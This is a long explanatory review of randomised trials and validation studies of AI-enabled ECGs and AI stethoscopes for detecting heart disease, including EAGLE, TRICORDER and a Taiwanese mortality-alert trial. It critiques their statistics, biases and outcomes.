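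Some external tests are harder than others. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) tested a model for low ejection fraction on 4,092 patients at three sites that had supplied no training data. But each site belonged to a health system whose other sites had supplied some. Sites in one system may share equipment, software and referral habits, so this is an easier test than testing at an unrelated hospital.

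Differences between electrocardiogram machines are hard to separate from differences between patients. To run EchoNext-Mini, Otabor and colleagues had to put the leads in the right order, halve the number of readings per second and calculate one interval with the formula the New York machines used. The Boston records lacked one of the model's inputs, the rate at which the heart's upper chambers beat, so the team entered zero, as the developers' instructions specify. If a hospital got one of these steps wrong, the model could lose accuracy without anyone noticing. The team also excluded poor-quality tracings and those with swapped leads or a pacemaker rhythm, all of which doctors see in practice.

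PRESENT-SHD reads an image of the tracing instead of the machine's data file, which should make it easier to install in a hospital with different machines. Printed layouts and image quality also vary, so it needs the same testing as models that read the data files.

### Sex, ethnic group and age

Otabor and colleagues found that the AUC differed little by sex or ethnic group. It was 0.80 for women and 0.78 for men, and it ranged from 0.78 for Hispanic patients to 0.81 for Asian patients. This is encouraging because the two hospitals serve different populations. About 69% of the Boston patients were white, compared with 29% of those in the New York dataset. Even with similar AUCs, however, the model could miss more disease in one group than in another if the same threshold is used for everyone.

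Age made a larger difference. The AUC was 0.77 for patients under 65, 0.75 for those aged 65 to 79, and 0.73 for those aged 80 or older. All three are lower than the overall AUC of 0.79. This can happen because 70% of the oldest group had structural disease, compared with 32% of the youngest, so a model can usually rank a sick 85-year-old above a healthy 45-year-old from age alone. Within an age group, it has to rely more on the tracing.

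A doctor already knows the patient's age, so the AUC within age groups better measures what the tracing adds. Developers could report it routinely and also compare their networks with a simple formula that uses age, sex and the standard measurements.

A patient's other conditions can also reduce accuracy. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that rECHOmmend, an earlier model for structural disease trained on more than two million tracings, had an AUC of 0.91 but did worse in patients who already had heart failure or a pacemaker. At the threshold where it caught 90% of cases, 42% of the patients it flagged had the disease (its positive predictive value).

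### Only patients who had a scan can supply a label

Developers can use only electrocardiograms from patients who also had an echocardiogram, because the label comes from the echocardiogram. Their data therefore leave out everyone whose doctor saw no reason for a scan. This form of label bias affects both the training and most of the tests. All of Otabor and colleagues' patients had been sent for an echocardiogram, and almost half had structural disease.

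The bias can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 people have a weak heart, 60 with a visibly abnormal tracing and 40 with a normal-looking one. Doctors scan 50 of the people with abnormal tracings but only 10 of those with normal-looking ones. If a model flags 90% of the abnormal tracings and 40% of the normal-looking ones, its sensitivity is 82% (49 of 60) among the scanned patients but 70% among all 100. The model tends to miss patients with normal-looking tracings, and these patients rarely enter the data because doctors rarely scan them.

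The bias can also make a model's specificity look too low. Patients who have a scan and turn out not to have the disease often have another heart problem, which makes them hard to distinguish from patients with the disease. Healthy people in the community may be easier to classify, so specificity could be higher there. Nobody can tell from hospital records which effect is larger.

Missing entries are a second source of error. EchoNext's developers treated a condition as absent if the echocardiogram report did not mention it. That was reasonable in New York, where staff almost always filled in the field for each condition, but the Boston staff graded aortic valve leaks in only a minority of reports. The AUC for this condition was 0.73 across all patients and 0.63 among those with a recorded grade. Otabor and colleagues think 0.73 is too high because the model gives low scores to the patients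 without a grade. They think 0.63 is too low because staff graded the valve when they already had a reason to look at it.

Studies that scan every participant avoid most of this bias. UK Biobank, for instance, has given tens of thousands of volunteers both an electrocardiogram and a heart MRI, whether or not they had symptoms. Volunteers tend to be healthier than average, so these results may not apply to everyone.

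### Choosing whom to screen

Models for rare diseases raise the most false alarms. When Mayo researchers introduced the model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. About one person in 500 has the disease. Of 10,000 people from the general population, the model would flag 17 of the 20 who have it and about 1,000 who don't, so its positive predictive value would be under 2%.

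One response is to test only patients whose history suggests a raised risk. In *TARGET-AI* (2026), Oikonomou, Batinica and colleagues combined two models to do this. The first selects the patients and was trained on 118 million entries from the health records of 159,322 people. The second checks their electrocardiograms for 27 kinds of structural heart disease and was trained on 754,533 pairs of electrocardiograms and echocardiograms. The second model's AUC was 0.90 for a weak left ventricle and 0.85 for a severely narrowed aortic valve.

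Choosing whom to screen produced fewer false positives than running the second model on everybody. Among 5,198 patients referred for their first echocardiogram, the median reduction across the diseases was 88%. Among 33,518 UK Biobank participants, the reduction was 62%, with no loss of sensitivity.

The UK Biobank result is more relevant to screening, and the fact that sensitivity did not fall matters as much as the 62% cut in false positives. Testing fewer people produces fewer false positives even if they are chosen at random, but it usually misses more disease too. For Mayo's model in a population where 1% have a weak heart, cutting false positives by 62% would raise the positive predictive value from 6% to about 14%, so six in seven people flagged would still not have a weak heart.

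The method depends on good records. People who rarely see a doctor have few entries from which to estimate risk, and they may also be the most likely to have undiagnosed disease. A health system that adopted the method would need to check that it was not missing these people.

### Do false positives turn out to be right later?

Developers who defend false positives as early warnings cite Attia and colleagues' study, in which people with false positives developed a weak heart at about four times the rate of those with negative results. The network may respond to heart muscle that already contracts abnormally, even though the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood.

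A fourfold rate can still mean a low absolute risk. If 2% of people with a negative result developed a weak heart within five years, about 8% of people with a false positive would, and the other 92% would have had a false alarm. The comparison may also be biased, because people with a positive result are likely to be older and have more risk factors, and doctors may scan them again more often and so find more disease.

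A fairer test is whether the tracing adds anything to what doctors already know. The American College of Cardiology's *JACC Featured Science* (2025) describes a study of 14,126 people that combined AI-ECG with the PREVENT equation for heart failure. The combination ranked people's near-term risk of heart failure better than the equation alone. So a positive result has some predictive value, though some of the people who developed heart failure soon afterwards may already have had it without knowing.

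The number of early warnings also depends on the model. In the same study, a model for weak pumping of the heart flagged 2.9% of participants, while one for poor relaxation flagged 11.1%.

Heart disease that develops after a false-positive result can count in a model's favour if developers present the model as a predictor of future disease and test it as one, with calibrated risks and a stated period. It does not justify lowering the false-positive rate afterwards, because a person who develops a weak heart four years after a normal scan did not have one on the day of the test. Anyone who counts such cases as successes should also count as failures the people who had a negative result and later fell ill.

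### Smartwatches

A smartwatch can record an electrocardiogram at home, but with one lead instead of 12. In 2022 Mayo researchers applied AI-ECG to Apple Watch recordings that patients had sent through an app. Medical Xpress reported that about 420 participants had an echocardiogram within 30 days of a recording, and 16 of them had a low ejection fraction. With 16 cases, each missed case lowers the model's sensitivity by about six percentage points.

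Large collections of watch recordings with matching echocardiograms are rare, so researchers usually train models on lead I of the hospital tracing, which runs between the two arms as a watch recording does. *Mismatch between lead I from the 12-Lead ECG and smartwatch ECG* (2025) describes differences between the two signals in sensors, noise and measurement, which mean that results on one may not apply to the other. *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG* (Brown, 2026) describes a newer model of this kind that researchers have yet to test on real watch recordings.

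In 2025, researchers at Yale tested whether a model trained on hospital electrocardiograms also works on smartwatch recordings. They trained it on one lead from more than 266,000 hospital tracings, with artificial noise added, and then recorded 600 people for 30 seconds each with an Apple Watch. HealthDay reports that the model was "88% accurate" at distinguishing people with structural heart disease from those without, and that it identified 86% of those with the disease. Particle News, which summarises other outlets, gives the model a score of 92% on single-lead signals from hospital equipment, so it seems to have been less accurate on the watch.

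Particle News reports that about 5% of the 600 people had structural disease, or 30 people, but the cases it lists add up to 21. If the 86% sensitivity means the model detected 18 of those 21, its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 95%. At the reported specificity of 87%, the model would also have flagged about 75 people without the disease, so roughly one in five flagged people had it. That share would be lower among typical watch owners, many of whom are young.

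The American Heart Association's *#ScientificSessions26 Late-Breaking Science announced* (2026) lists two studies from its November 2026 meeting that address some of these gaps. WATCH-LV tested AI-ECG detection of weak left ventricles on watches from different manufacturers and with repeated recordings at home. PROVAR+ tested whether electrocardiograms sent in from underserved populations could identify structural disease and help decide who gets an echocardiogram first.

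Repeated recordings could help, because averaging several results reduces the effect of a noisy one. But if one positive result in ten recordings were enough to send someone for a scan, healthy people would have ten chances of a false alarm. Watch studies should therefore report accuracy per person as well as per recording, using the rule that would decide in practice who gets a scan.

### How to test whether accuracy carries over

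An independent team could test several finished models, with their thresholds fixed in advance, in unrelated hospitals in several countries. The study would include every adult who had an electrocardiogram for any reason, and a second group drawn at random from the general population. Participants would have an echocardiogram as part of the study, whether or not a doctor suspected disease.

Scanning everyone would be expensive, but the team could scan all the people a model flagged and a random fifth of the rest. If 1% of 50,000 people had a weak heart, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 86% would flag about 7,400 people. A fifth of the others would be about 8,500, so the study would need around 16,000 scans instead of 50,000. It would find about 14 of the 70 or so cases the model missed, which would place the sensitivity between roughly 79% and 92%. Testing several models at once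 would take more scans, because each would flag some people the others didn't.

A study could isolate the effect of the recording device by taking electrocardiograms from a few hundred patients, with and without disease, on two hospital machines and a watch within the same hour. Differences in a model's output for the same patient would then come mostly from the equipment.

The team should report sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration for each condition at each site, and the AUC within age groups. If a model kept its sensitivity at nearly every site after a simple correction of its predicted risks, a new hospital could adopt it after a short local check. If the results varied widely between sites, each hospital would need to study the model on its own scans before relying on it. If a model worked in hospital patients but missed much more disease in the population sample, hospitals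 could use it to set the order of their waiting lists but should not use it for screening.

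## Whether alerts lead doctors to diagnose more heart disease

Trials have given mixed results on whether models lead doctors to diagnose more heart disease. In the main American trial, AI-ECG alerts produced about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. A much larger British trial found no increase in diagnoses when general practices received an AI stethoscope. The trials differ in many ways, but alerts seem to work best when the software runs automatically on a test the patient has already had and the doctor can easily take the next step.

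### Why researchers randomise practices instead of patients

Suppose a clinic introduces AI-ECG alerts, and diagnoses of weak hearts rise by a third over the next year. The alerts may have caused the rise, but the clinic may also have hired a cardiologist or bought a second ultrasound machine. Comparing doctors who use the tool with doctors who don't has the same problem, because doctors who like new tools may also look harder for disease. If researchers randomly choose who gets the alerts, these differences even out on average.

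Trials that randomise individual patients can understate the effect of alerts. A doctor who gets alerts about half of her patients may learn what kind of person the model flags and start ordering scans for similar people in the other half, so diagnoses would rise in both groups. Researchers avoid this by randomising whole practices, care teams or doctors, which they call cluster randomisation.

There are also practical reasons to randomise practices rather than individual patients. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, the protocol for the British trial, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) chose practices because the National Health Service (NHS) organises its clinical, financial and data rules at that level. It would also be hard to stop doctors who had the new stethoscope in their consulting rooms from using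 it on patients in the control group.

The drawback is that patients of the same practice resemble one another, so each extra patient adds less information:

effective number of patients = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

N is the number of patients, m is the average number per practice, and r is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between practices. The American trial had 22,641 patients, or about 189 per care team. If r were 0.01, as in the British protocol, these patients would provide about as much information as 7,900 individually randomised patients.

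### EAGLE: alerts about electrocardiograms already taken

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the American trial, EAGLE. Mayo Clinic researchers randomised 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The patients were adults without known heart failure who had an electrocardiogram during routine care.

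Mayo's model analyzed every tracing in both groups, but only clinicians in the intervention group saw the results, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. A positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians got further emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining it. The researchers counted new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days.

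| | Alerts | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 11,573 | 11,068 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| New diagnosis | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| **Patients the model flagged (6%)** | | |
| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| New diagnosis | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The odds of a diagnosis were 32% higher with alerts, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.007). The abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.61 for the odds ratio. The lower limit is probably a misprint for 1.08, because 1.08 would fit both the P value and the estimated odds ratio of 1.32.

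For every 100 flagged patients, the alerts led to about 11 or 12 more scans and 5 more diagnoses. If all the diagnoses came from scans, about four in ten of the extra scans showed a weak heart, nearly the same yield as the scans doctors ordered without alerts (14.5 diagnoses from 38.1 scans). The patients scanned only because of an alert were therefore about as likely to have the disease as those doctors would have scanned anyway, which is good evidence that the model added something to the doctors' own judgement.

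The flagged patients account for only about three of the five extra diagnoses per 1,000. The other two were among patients with negative results, and clinicians received no email about these patients. These two extra diagnoses may be due to chance, or the trial may have made clinicians more alert to weak hearts in general.

EAGLE's result may not apply fully to other health systems. Mayo built the model, ran the trial and sent the reminders, and another hospital might not follow up with its doctors as persistently. The trial also counted any ejection fraction up to 50% as a diagnosis, although Mayo had trained the model to find values of 35% or less, so some of the extra diagnoses were probably of mild disease.

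*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial on hospital wards in Taiwan, where alerts also led to more diagnoses, but in a different way. According to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, the alerts mainly prompted ward doctors to consult a cardiologist. The total number of echocardiograms did not rise, but more of them showed disease.

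### TRICORDER: a stethoscope that doctors could choose to use

In Britain, 70–80% of new heart failure diagnoses come only after an emergency hospital admission, although most of these patients had seen a GP beforehand. The TRICORDER team hoped that a digital stethoscope made by the American company Eko Health would help GPs find the disease earlier. It records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a single-lead electrocardiogram. Three algorithms then give a yes-or-no result for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

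Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) published the results in the *Lancet*. They randomised 205 general practices. The 96 that received the stethoscopes and training had 701,933 registered patients, and the 109 that carried on as usual had 851,242. Clinicians decided when to use the device, and 972 of them recorded 12,725 examinations with it over 12 months.

The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients. When practices were compared as randomised (intention to treat), the rate in those assigned the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The device also did not shift diagnoses from hospital to the community. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that detection of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly either.

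Medcalf reports 1,342 new heart failure cases in the stethoscope practices and 1,984 in the others. That is 1.9 and 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients, a ratio of about 0.82. The published ratio is 0.94, presumably because it adjusts for differences between the practices or in how long the researchers followed them.

This is a fairly precise negative result. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise of about a quarter (22% according to the protocol, but 27% when calculated from the rates it gives), and the confidence interval excludes anything above 2%. Giving practices this stethoscope, with one training session and no obligation to use it, did not lead to a worthwhile increase in heart failure diagnoses within a year.

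### Why the doubled detection rate cannot replace the main result

The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis, comparing patients whom doctors had examined with the device to similar patients from the control practices. Those examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure (1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease.

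But doctors had chosen these patients, and would probably have sent many of those with breathlessness or swelling for tests anyway. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains that patients in the comparison group needed only one face-to-face consultation, with or without a stethoscope. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to the records they needed. A reader's comment on the same page quotes the *Lancet* paper as saying that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease.

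Statistical matching can correct for age and recorded illnesses, but not for a doctor's unrecorded suspicions. Lumley concludes that the difference could be a real benefit, but that the evidence for it no longer comes from randomisation.

The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the main result. The 12,725 examinations covered at most 1.8% of the registered patients. Suppose each was of a different person, and 1% of these people, or 127, would have been diagnosed with heart failure within the year without the device. Multiplying that by 2.33 would add about 170 diagnoses and raise the stethoscope practices' total by more than a tenth, well outside the confidence interval. If the examined patients had only the average risk of all registered patients, about 0.2%, the total would still rise by 2–3%, at the edge of the interval. Much of the doubling probably reflects whom doctors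 chose to examine, unless diagnoses fell among the patients they did not examine with the device.

An English trial of machine-learning screening for atrial fibrillation shows the same pattern. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm problem in 5.63% of high-risk people in the screening group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those in the screening group who had the test, the figure was 9.41%. People who attend a heart test may differ from those who don't, so the comparison between the full groups is again the fair one. The confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.77 to 1.73, so this trial, unlike TRICORDER, does not rule out a substantial benefit.

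### How the press and the investigators presented TRICORDER

The public heard about the as-used figures first, because the team presented them at a conference in August 2025, after the trial had ended. The *Guardian* reported that patients examined with the device were "twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure". Euronews (2025) reported the same and wrongly described the 1.5 million people in the study as patients with symptoms of heart failure. They were everyone registered with the 205 practices, and most were never examined with the device.

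The *Lancet* paper put the intention-to-treat result first, but much of the publicity led with other claims. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) opens with the "increased detection" among examined patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) first claims that the device could help detect serious heart conditions faster, and later notes that overall diagnoses did not rise significantly. It also reports that two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to a blood test or scan.

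The investigators blame low use, extra steps and poor links with record systems, not the algorithms. By the end of the 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or rarely used it. Each clinician had to install a smartphone app, pair it with the stethoscope and have a connection good enough to send the recording for analysis.

Low use is only part of the explanation, because doctors used the device more in total than the researchers had planned for. In the protocol, the researchers assumed at least 60 examinations per practice per year, and the practices averaged about 133. They also considered fewer than five recordings a month per practice a reason to step in, and the average was about 11. A few enthusiastic practices may account for much of this use, but the plan seems to have been too optimistic about how much a few examinations could raise a whole practice's diagnosis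 rate.

Heavier use of the algorithms might not have found much more disease. The same StatsChat reader reports that the *Lancet* paper put the device's sensitivity at only 20–40%, though he was unsure how the researchers had established who was really ill. Hinze describes a separate study of 357 older patients in which the AI stethoscope detected 92% of significant valve disease, compared with 46% for an ordinary stethoscope. But only 13 patients had valve disease that a listener could hear, trained study staff, rather than GPs, used the device, and several authors had worked for the manufacturer.

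### When doctors can act without another scan

An alert about atrial fibrillation is easier for a doctor to check, because the rhythm is usually visible on the tracing once someone points it out. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) tested such alerts at two hospitals in Taiwan. The researchers randomised 233 non-cardiologist doctors, who treated 17,817 emergency and ward patients. The software looked for atrial fibrillation in patients at risk of stroke who had no earlier diagnosis and took no anticoagulants. It detected the condition in 275 of these patients in the alert group and 245 in the control group, whose doctors received no alerts.

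The alerts raised the rate of atrial fibrillation diagnoses by 40% (confidence interval 3% to 90%). Within 90 days of leaving hospital, 23.3% of the flagged patients in the alert group had started one of the newer anticoagulants, compared with 12.0% in the control group. More than three-quarters of the flagged patients in the alert group did not start these drugs, though some may have had a high risk of bleeding and some of the alerts may have been wrong. Strokes and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only 520 flagged patients the trial had little chance of detecting a difference.

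Chest CT scans that doctors order for other reasons, such as lung disease, also often show calcium deposits in the coronary arteries, a sign of fatty plaque. Ron Blankstein, a cardiac imaging specialist in Boston, said in *SCCT* that radiologists often ignore these deposits or mention them only deep in the report (Hall, 2026). An algorithm can measure the calcium automatically, and the doctor can then prescribe a statin.

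Blankstein's team tested alerts to doctors in *AI INFORM Trial* (2026), by Huck, Blair and colleagues. They randomised 660 patients aged 40 to 75 who had calcium on a chest CT from the past three years and no known coronary disease. All either took no cholesterol-lowering drugs or still had high cholesterol despite taking them. For about half the patients, the doctor received an email and a message in the patient's electronic record. Within six months, 42.5% of those patients had started cholesterol-lowering treatment or moved to a stronger one, compared with 10.1% of the rest. After a year, the figures were 62.7% and 19.1%.

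LDL cholesterol, which statins lower, fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notified group and 4 mg/dL in the other. Many patients evidently took the drugs. The two groups had about the same number of further heart tests. In an earlier randomised project at Stanford, however, notification raised further testing from 2% to 15%, as well as raising statin prescriptions from 7% to 51%. Researchers there notified patients as well as doctors, which may have increased demand for tests. Stanford researchers later ran NOTIFY-PICTURE, which the American College of Cardiology describes as a trial of real-time notification.

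These are the largest effects in any of the alert trials, but they are effects on prescribing, and nobody had to confirm a new diagnosis. The benefit to patients is less certain. The European Society of Cardiology reported in August 2026 that the CorCal Outcomes trial found no difference in cardiovascular events between people whose statin decisions were based on a calcium measurement and those whose decisions were based on ordinary risk factors, though there were too few events for a firm answer. In AI INFORM, nine people died in the notified group and two in the other. Five of the nine deaths were not cardiovascular, and numbers this small can differ by chance, but the larger multicentre trial still under way should check whether deaths differ between groups. Nanox.AI, whose software the trial used, helped fund it.

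### When every patient gets the confirming test

Nigeria has the world's highest reported rate of peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart around childbirth. Its symptoms, such as breathlessness and swelling, resemble those of a normal pregnancy. In *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population*, Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,232 pregnant women and new mothers at six teaching hospitals and analysed the 1,195 who completed the first visit. Staff examined women in the screening group with an AI stethoscope and a 12-lead AI-ECG. All women in this group also had an echocardiogram at the start, regardless of the AI results. Women in the control group had an echocardiogram only if their doctor ordered one.

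The team counted a case in the screening group only if the algorithm had flagged the woman and an echocardiogram confirmed an ejection fraction below 50%. Screening with the stethoscope found 24 cases among 587 women (4.1%), compared with 12 among 608 (2.0%) under usual care, or one extra case for every 47 women screened. The 12-lead model found 20 cases, but the difference from usual care could be due to chance.

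The trial shows that the stethoscope can pick out women with a weak heart. Among women with usable recordings at the first visit, it flagged 122, including 22 of the 23 who had a weak heart. But the trial does not show that alerts change what doctors do, because women in the screening group had scans whether or not the stethoscope flagged them. In the control group, some doctors may have suspected a weak heart but not confirmed it because the woman would have had to pay for the scan.

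Scanning every woman without AI would have found one more case than the stethoscope did. The algorithm would help by cutting the number of scans from 580 to 122, which matters in a country with about 450 cardiologists for more than 200 million people.

Twelve women died in the screening group and three in the control group. Most of the difference came from kidney failure, infections and unknown causes, and it is hard to see how an electrocardiogram or ultrasound scan could have led to those. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that they heard about a larger share of the deaths in the screening group, because staff had closer contact with those families and Nigeria has no national death register. This is plausible but untested, so a follow-up trial should trace every participant in both groups equally carefully.

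### Why the results differ

| Trial | To get a result, the doctor had to | Next step | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | do nothing extra | echocardiogram | 50% of flagged patients |
| TRICORDER | choose to use the device | blood test, then echocardiogram | 10% of UK patients complete this on time |
| Taiwan, atrial fibrillation | do nothing extra | check the tracing, prescribe | 23% started an anticoagulant |
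| Nigeria | do nothing extra (study staff did it) | echocardiogram | all, by design |
| AI INFORM | do nothing extra | prescribe | 43% within six months |

TRICORDER was the only trial in which a busy doctor had to remember the tool, pick it up and get it working before there could be an alert. In EAGLE and the Taiwanese trial, the software ran on electrocardiograms that doctors had already ordered. This probably explains part of the difference in results, and it is a reason to build models into hospital systems rather than give doctors new devices.

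Access to the confirming test also differed. EAGLE's clinicians could order an echocardiogram themselves. A British GP who suspects heart failure normally sends the patient for a blood test first, and the result determines how urgently the patient gets an echocardiogram and sees a specialist. Waiting times vary widely by region, according to Kelshiker and colleagues' protocol. Some patients flagged late may therefore have been diagnosed after the trial ended, or not at all.

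Doctors often did not act on the alerts, even where acting was easy. Half of EAGLE's flagged patients had no scan within 90 days, despite the reminders. If the unscanned patients had weak hearts as often as the scanned ones, clinicians missed about as many cases as they found. But a doctor who considers an alert may have a good reason not to order a scan, such as the patient having terminal cancer or a scan a month earlier. To count how many alerts doctors ignore, researchers would have to record the reasons for not ordering scans, which EAGLE's follow-up emails asked clinicians to give.

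The trials also measured diagnoses in different populations. EAGLE included patients who had an electrocardiogram, and about 2% of them received a new diagnosis. TRICORDER included everyone registered with a practice, nearly all of whom had no reason to see a doctor about their heart. This suits a health service deciding whether to buy the device for every practice, but it averages any benefit to the few patients examined over everyone registered. EAGLE also ran its model in the control group without showing doctors the results, so it could compare flagged patients across the two groups. TRICORDER could not make that comparison because it had no data on which control patients the device would have flagged.

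### A trial that could separate the model from the care around it

Researchers could randomise practices to four groups. One would get alerts, one would get guaranteed echocardiograms within two weeks for any patient whose doctor requested one, one would get both, and one would carry on as usual. The model would analyse every electrocardiogram in all four groups, but doctors in the two groups without alerts would not see the results. In a stethoscope trial, every practice would receive the same recording device, but only half would see the algorithm's output.

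The main outcome would be new, confirmed diagnoses among the patients the model flagged, analysed by intention to treat. To detect a rise like EAGLE's, from 14.5% to 19.5%, each group would need roughly 1,000 flagged patients, or about 16,000 electrocardiograms. The trial would be about three times the size of EAGLE. It should run in health systems that did not build the model, without researchers sending doctors follow-up emails, and last at least a year to show whether doctors stop responding to the alerts.

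The team should also scan a random sample of flagged patients who had no echocardiogram, to estimate how much disease doctors missed in each group. It should report how severe the new cases were and how many scans it took to find each one.

If alerts increased diagnoses with or without faster scans, the developers' case would be much stronger. If alerts helped only when scans were quick, hospitals would need to expand their ultrasound services before installing the model. If quick scans found as much disease without alerts as with them, the money would be better spent on scanners and staff.

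## Whether patients live longer or have fewer cardiac events

A few trials have reported fewer deaths or cardiovascular events when doctors used AI, but none has shown that people live longer because a model found their undiagnosed heart disease. The best-known trial tested an alarm that flagged hospital patients at high risk of dying from any cause. Another tested software that helped doctors treat people who had just had a stroke. Randomised trials of models that look for undiagnosed heart disease have mostly measured diagnoses and prescriptions rather than deaths or cardiovascular events.

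### From an alert to a longer life

An alert about a weak heart can prolong a patient's life only if the patient has the disease, the doctor orders a scan, and doctors would otherwise have missed the disease long enough for it to do harm. The doctor must then prescribe a treatment that works at this early stage, and the patient must take it.

The number of patients affected shrinks at each step from alert to diagnosis to prevented event. In EAGLE, the American AI-ECG trial, alerts produced about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If each of those five people had a 30% chance of dying or entering hospital with heart failure over the next five years, and treatment cut that chance by a third, the alerts would prevent half an event per 1,000 patients, or one per 2,000. That might be a good return on cheap software, but it would amount to about six events among the 11,573 patients in EAGLE's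 alert group, far too few for the trial to detect.

A Danish trial that used no AI shows how much can be lost at the later steps. *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke* (Svendsen and colleagues, 2021) reports the LOOP study, which randomised 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke. A quarter of them received a small recorder under the skin that monitored their heart rhythm continuously. Doctors recommended anticoagulants if it detected atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or more. Follow-up lasted a little over five years.

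| | Recorder | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started an anticoagulant | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or a clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |

In LOOP, the recorder led to 196 more diagnoses and 11 fewer strokes or clots per 1,000 people. The difference in strokes or clots could be due to chance, since the hazard ratio (the event rate in one group divided by the rate in the other) was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.05. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from screening. But the best estimate is that nearly tripling the number of diagnoses reduced strokes or clots by only a fifth, probably because many of the extra cases were brief episodes that carry little risk.

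### A mortality alarm in two Taiwanese hospitals

The strongest evidence that an AI-ECG alert can save lives is *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024). Its model uses the electrocardiogram to estimate the patient's risk of death, rather than to detect a particular disease. The cardiologist Eric Topol notes in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had mortality as its main outcome.

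The researchers recruited 39 senior doctors in emergency departments and wards at two hospitals, along with 15,965 of their patients. According to the team's conference abstract, *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality* (Lin, Lin and Liu), they randomised patients rather than doctors, so a doctor could receive alerts about some patients but not others.

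The software sent the doctor a warning if a patient's score was higher than 95% of scores in an earlier reference population. Emergency and ward patients are sicker than that population, so about 10% of them scored above the threshold. The warning stated that the tracing indicated a high risk of death. It also included a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions", according to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*. Doctors could open the tracing and the prediction, but the warning included no diagnosis or treatment recommendation. Patients in the control group received routine care.

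| Within 90 days | Alerts | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Deaths, high-risk patients | about 16% | about 23% | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
| Cardiac deaths, high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

The percentages in the middle row are calculated from the hazard ratio and Topol's figure of seven fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. If the two groups were equal in size, about 290 patients died in the alert group and 340 in the control group. Each group would have had about 800 high-risk patients, so seven fewer deaths per 100 comes to 56 fewer deaths, which accounts for the whole difference between the groups. This makes it more likely that the alerts caused the fall, because if the alert group had been healthier by chance, fewer of its low-risk patients should have died too.

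High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group. Topol says an alert typically led to a transfer to an intensive care unit and made doctors more aware of the danger.

### What could explain the fall in deaths

Fewer cardiac deaths account for less than half of the effect. Among 800 high-risk patients in each group, the reported percentages correspond to about 2 cardiac deaths with alerts and 19 without. That difference is 17 of the 56 or so deaths avoided, and the other 39 would have had other causes. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that a high score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis in the control group, so the model seems to detect severe illness whatever its cause. The trial therefore supports using AI-ECG as an early warning system in hospitals, but it provides little evidence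 on whether finding a hidden valve problem or a weak heart prolongs life.

The 93% fall in cardiac deaths is too large to accept without question. Few treatments in cardiology have an effect nearly that large, and the confidence interval also includes a fall of 44%. There were so few cardiac deaths that a handful of cases, or disagreements about what a patient died of, could change the result. Deaths from all causes are a safer measure because nobody has to decide on the cause.

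The benefit may have come from doctors taking a second look at their patients. A doctor who returns to the bedside may notice an infection or a low potassium level unrelated to the electrocardiogram. If so, a simpler trigger, such as the scores nurses calculate from pulse, blood pressure and breathing, might save as many lives. The trial had no group whose doctors received warnings from such a score, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from receiving any warning.

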